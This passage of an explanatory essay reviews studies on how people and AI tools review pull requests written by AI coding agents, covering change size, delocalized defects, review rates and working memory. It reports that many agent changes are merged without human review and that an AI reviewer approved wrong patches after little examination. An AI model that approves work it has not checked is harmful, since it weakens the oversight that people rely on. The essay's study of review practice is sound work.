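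Other comparisons give mixed results. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), people's changes touched clearly more files (Cliff's delta of 0.45). If we pick one change of each kind at random, the chance that the human one touches more files is 45 percentage points higher than the chance that the agent's does. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports a negligible difference in the same direction. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) compared 11,867 changes by agents with 44,878 by people from the same projects. The median was three files for both, but the agents' changes had somewhat more lines and touched slightly more top-level folders (a difference of 0.21 standard deviations). If the folder counts followed a bell curve, a random agent change would touch more top-level folders than a random human one about 56% of the time.

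The two results on folders may conflict only because the researchers counted differently. Pham and Ghaleb counted the folder that directly contains each file. By that method, edits to `src/auth/login.js` and `src/ui/button.js` are in two folders, though both are in the top-level folder `src`. Neither count measures whether the edited parts are related. The jEdit column change had a delocalized defect in two files with nearly the same name.

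Nothing in these studies suggests that the typical agent change is much larger or more scattered than the typical human one. But unusually large or scattered changes are more likely to overload a reviewer, and the medians don't show how common those are. The median can be three files even if a few changes touch a hundred. Pham and Ghaleb also warn that agents' abilities change quickly, and their data end in July 2025.

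Developers' own impressions are less reassuring. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company, conducted in July and August 2026 after interviews with 24 others. Each question about what had changed since AI-assisted coding went to a random subset, and about 240 to 320 people answered it. Of those who answered the question about overly large changes, 60% said they came across them more often than before, and 13% less often.

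The survey and the GitHub data can both be right. The survey is more recent and was done at a single company. It also covers every change people review, including those that a developer wrote with AI and submitted as their own. A GitHub study can easily count these as human-written. If AI makes them longer, as well as the changes that agents submit, a comparison of "human" and agent changes may show no difference.

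### Do they contain more delocalized defects?

Nobody appears to have compared the number of delocalized defects in agents' changes with the number in people's. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% of respondents said they saw subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often. Plenty of subtly incorrect code is wrong for local reasons, though, so these figures don't show whether delocalized defects have become more common. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way nearly everybody viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. This sounds like a delocalized defect, since the fix worked with the code around it but not with code elsewhere.

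Respondents also tended to see more code that duplicated something the program could already do (39% said more often, 26% less often), though this result was not quite significant. An agent that has not found an existing function may write a second one. Nothing in the change itself mentions the older function, so a reviewer will notice the duplication only if they already know that function exists. This depends much more on long-term knowledge of the program than on working memory.

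In one example from Farrag, an agent had written documentation on evaluating data in batches, and the reviewer recommended a different version of the function it described, from a file the agent had not edited. Farrag also compared reviewers' comments on agents' and people's pull requests in 1,845 shared projects. Reviewers of both mentioned existing code outside the change more often in larger programs, and any additional increase for agents was too small to matter by a limit set in advance. If agents' changes depended much more on distant code, reviewers might mention it more, but they can only mention connections they have noticed.

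Code written by agents does not last as long as code written by people. Pham and Ghaleb found that 7.3% of the functions and classes added by agents were later removed, compared with 4.1% of those added by people. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. Teams remove code for many reasons, and Pham and Ghaleb think the difference could arise because agents often work on tests and documentation, which change quickly.

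### Who reviews them?

The researchers behind *3100 Opinions* recorded who took part in reviewing each merged pull request. The table gives the average share per project, from about May 2025 to February 2026:

| People who reviewed the change | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who submitted it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
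| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The person who submits an agent's change is the developer who gave the agent its task. If we count this developer as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agents' changes had an independent review, compared with 48.0% of people's. If we count the developer as the author, the figure for agents falls to 25.4%. Neither role fits well, because these developers know what they asked for but don't have an author's memory of writing the code, and they may not have read all of it.

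Teams have become more careful. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent changes had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for changes written by people. Over the same period, the median time from submission to merging rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours for agents' changes, and from about five hours to eight for people's.

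Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 agent pull requests from the same collection that Pham and Ghaleb used. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had comments only from AI tools, and 15.9% had human reviewers. The low rate of human review partly reflects which projects used agents most. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part in 30.1% of the agent pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones.

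About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. If we leave out these instructions and messages to other automated tools, reviewers wrote 0.43 comments per agent pull request (4,164 on 9,616) and 0.74 per human one (4,128 on 5,574). These counts still include remarks such as "thanks". Duma and colleagues did not allow for the size of the changes, and they had to count a silent approval as no review, even if the person had read the code carefully.

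These records show that agents' changes get less human discussion, but not how many defects reviewers miss. In the jEdit experiment, people found swapped arguments about half as often in a large change as in a small one. There is no obvious reason reviewers would do better when an agent wrote the large change.

### Time, context, willingness or memory?

Newman and colleagues asked developers how often they met particular problems in review. The last two columns compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding:

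| Problem | At least half the time | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| I spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Most of these answers concern time and missing explanations. Developers also reported that review drained them more than before (56% agreed, 24% disagreed) and that they had less patience and focus for it (53% agreed, 19% disagreed). One interviewee said they no longer had the patience "to sit and read line by line".

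Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* About half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests, and 77.8% said they had more to review since such pull requests became common. When asked what makes them postpone or skip one, 64.9% chose a vague description, 51.0% a very large change with no clear division into parts, and 46.4% unfamiliar code without an explanation. Reviewers may postpone a very large change because they expect to lose track of it or because they expect the review to take too long.

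The same survey asked which changes people would accept without further explanation if the automated checks passed. For a refactoring, 52.3% would accept a person's version and 19.7% an AI's, the largest gap among eight kinds of change. A refactoring is correct only if everything that depends on the code still works, so reviewers seem to know where delocalized defects are likely. The question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, which probably exaggerates the gap. People don't always act on this caution. According to *3100 Opinions*, in projects that merge some changes without review, 41% of agents' refactorings had no human review.

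*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* draws on blog posts and online discussions to suggest several explanations for weaker reviews. People skim when there is more code, and polished code makes them less suspicious. When no person formed the intention behind the code, reviewers also have nothing to compare it with. These are hypotheses based on what practitioners believe, and none of them assumes that a change exceeds the reviewer's working memory.

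Memory may still be part of the reason. A reviewer in a hurry relies on what they remember of a method instead of looking at it again. One who has no explanation of the change has to work out its purpose while keeping track of its details. More time or a better explanation could help partly by reducing how much the reviewer has to hold in mind. The surveys can't separate these effects. People also may not notice a higher load, and there was a hint of this in the reaction-time experiment by White and colleagues.

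No study seems to have measured reviewers' working memory, or how many delocalized defects they find, when they review changes written by coding agents. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites the 2019 experiment on working memory, but participants in that experiment reviewed changes to jEdit years before coding agents existed.

### Lines, pairs and relations

The number of lines in a change is a poor guide to how much a reviewer must hold in mind. The jEdit column change had 31 lines, and about a quarter of participants missed its swapped arguments. An agent that renames a method and updates 99 calls to it may edit 100 lines in dozens of files, but the reviewer has only one simple idea to remember.

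Counting pairs seems more relevant to delocalized defects, since a reviewer has to compare one part with another. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parts:

```
pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

 21 parts:   21 × 20 / 2 =   210
100 parts:  100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950
```

Large change B in the jEdit experiment had 21 parts. An agent's change with 100 parts would have nearly five times as many parts and almost 24 times as many pairs of parts. Reviewers don't need to compare most of these pairs, because most parts of a change are unrelated. If each part is related to four others on average, 21 parts have 42 relations and 100 parts have 200, so the number of relations grows only as fast as the number of parts. Reviewers can check these relations a few at a time.

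Familiar patterns reduce the number further. The renamed method has 99 relations, one to each call, but they form a single chunk because they are all the same. Checking such a change takes little working memory, but it still takes time and attention, because the reviewer has to look for calls that the agent missed or should have left alone. One respondent to the survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues asks for smaller steps even when a generated change "is mechanical but spread across many files".

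No reviewer can hold even a medium-sized change in mind at once, whether a person or an agent wrote it, so this limit can't show that agents have made matters worse. A better question is how many unfamiliar relations a reviewer has to hold in mind at one moment to notice a defect.

Suppose an agent adds personal discounts to a web shop. One part of the change makes a product's price depend on the customer. Another part, in a different file, saves the discounted price in a cache so the program doesn't have to calculate it again. The agent did not edit the cache's own code, which looks up prices by product only. The program would therefore show one customer's discount to everyone else.

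To notice this, the reviewer has to combine three facts: the price depends on the customer, the cache stores the price after the discount, and the cache does not distinguish between customers. If the agent adds 50 unrelated parts to the same change, the chance of a miss probably rises, because the facts are harder to find and the reviewer has more to read between them. But the reviewer still has to hold only those three facts in mind when comparing them. A developer who has seen personal data leak through a shared cache before may recognise the situation as one chunk.

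By this measure, a small change can be harder than a large one, and agents could add to the load without writing larger changes. If they alter a program faster than people can learn it, reviewers will have fewer chunks to rely on. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues said that the rate of change made dependencies in the code very hard to know. But the survey gives little support for a general decline in how well reviewers know the code. Respondents were divided on whether review had become less useful for keeping up their understanding of the program (43% agreed and 38% disagreed). They also reported no clear change in how often code broke the project's conventions, a problem that would make the code less familiar.

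### Smaller changes and better explanations

Agents can also make changes easier to review. Some already produce compact changes with a single purpose, according to *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*. A team can tell an agent to split its work into several pull requests, which takes the agent little effort, whereas a person may resent the extra work. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 18% of respondents had used or seen a rule that blocks changes above a certain size or complexity. But splitting a change can make delocalized defects harder to find. If a call is in Monday's pull request and its definition is in Thursday's, the reviewer has to remember the call for days or look it up again.

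Agents can also write explanations. In the same survey, 47% said that descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before AI-assisted coding, while 20% said more often. Descriptions have apparently improved, although authors have become less able to answer questions about their own changes. A reviewer may therefore have a good description but nobody who can explain what it leaves out.

Pham and Ghaleb used a language model to measure how closely agents' descriptions matched their changes, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. For single commits, agents' messages matched the code slightly better than people's did (0.72 versus 0.68). For whole pull requests, agents' descriptions matched the commit messages slightly less well than people's did (0.86 versus 0.88). Reviewers would most need the pull request description to explain connections between distant parts of the change, but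 the difference there is very small. A close match doesn't mean that the change is correct.

### Can AI reviewers make up for limited memory?

An AI reviewer can open every definition and caller in a program and process far more text than a person can keep in working memory. This should help with delocalized defects, but results vary widely. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) summarises tests of recall, the share of known problems that a tool finds. On one benchmark, single tools found 20% to 32% and four tools together found 41.5%. On another, the best tool found 73% to 77%. On a third, only about 5% of the comments were correct when recall was high. The summary does not separate delocalized defects from local ones.

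The main experiment in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* tested three AI reviewers on instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. The reviewers had access to the whole project, but found only 1.3%, 3.2% and 3.9% of the valid concerns that people had raised. They did best, at 6% to 7%, on outdated instructions, which a tool can check against the code. They mostly missed problems that depend on background knowledge that developers have never written down, which neither searching the project nor a larger memory can supply.

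AI reviewers can also approve a change without much examination. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested three of Anthropic's models on plausible-looking patches, some of which were wrong. One of the models, Opus, wrote more and used tools more often at the high effort setting than at the low one. At the low setting it accepted 37 wrong patches, 31 of them after writing intermediate reasoning and six without any. Like people, AI reviewers find fewer bugs in larger changes.

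In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) explain why an AI reviewer's high use of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, does not show a high cognitive load. They had AI agents running on three different language models review and repair 465 pull requests that other agents had written. They compared the number of tokens used with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 for how easy code is to maintain. The score comes from CodeScene, a company where one of the researchers works.

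The AI reviewers used 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens for each additional point of CodeHealth. On code with low scores, they took more steps and read more text but did not write more comments. This resembles a person repeatedly rereading difficult code, but Gullstrand Heander and colleagues decline to call it cognitive load because that would imply that a limited resource was running out. They measured only steps and text, and most reviews used a fraction of the text the models could process at once.

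File length is a simpler explanation. The median file had 2,146 lines in the group with the lowest scores and 128 in the group with the highest. The agents could read at most 500 lines at a time, so they would need five steps to read the longer file in full and one to read the shorter. Once the researchers allowed for file length, CodeHealth no longer had a significant connection with token use. A long file may tire a person too, but we can't tell from the number of tokens whether a person would have to hold more facts in mind.

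Developers already use AI to help with reviews. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 79% of those asked how they use it said it helps them understand a change or guides their review, and 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews. But those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews. The researchers suggest that people turn to AI because they have too much to review. More than half (54%) said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.
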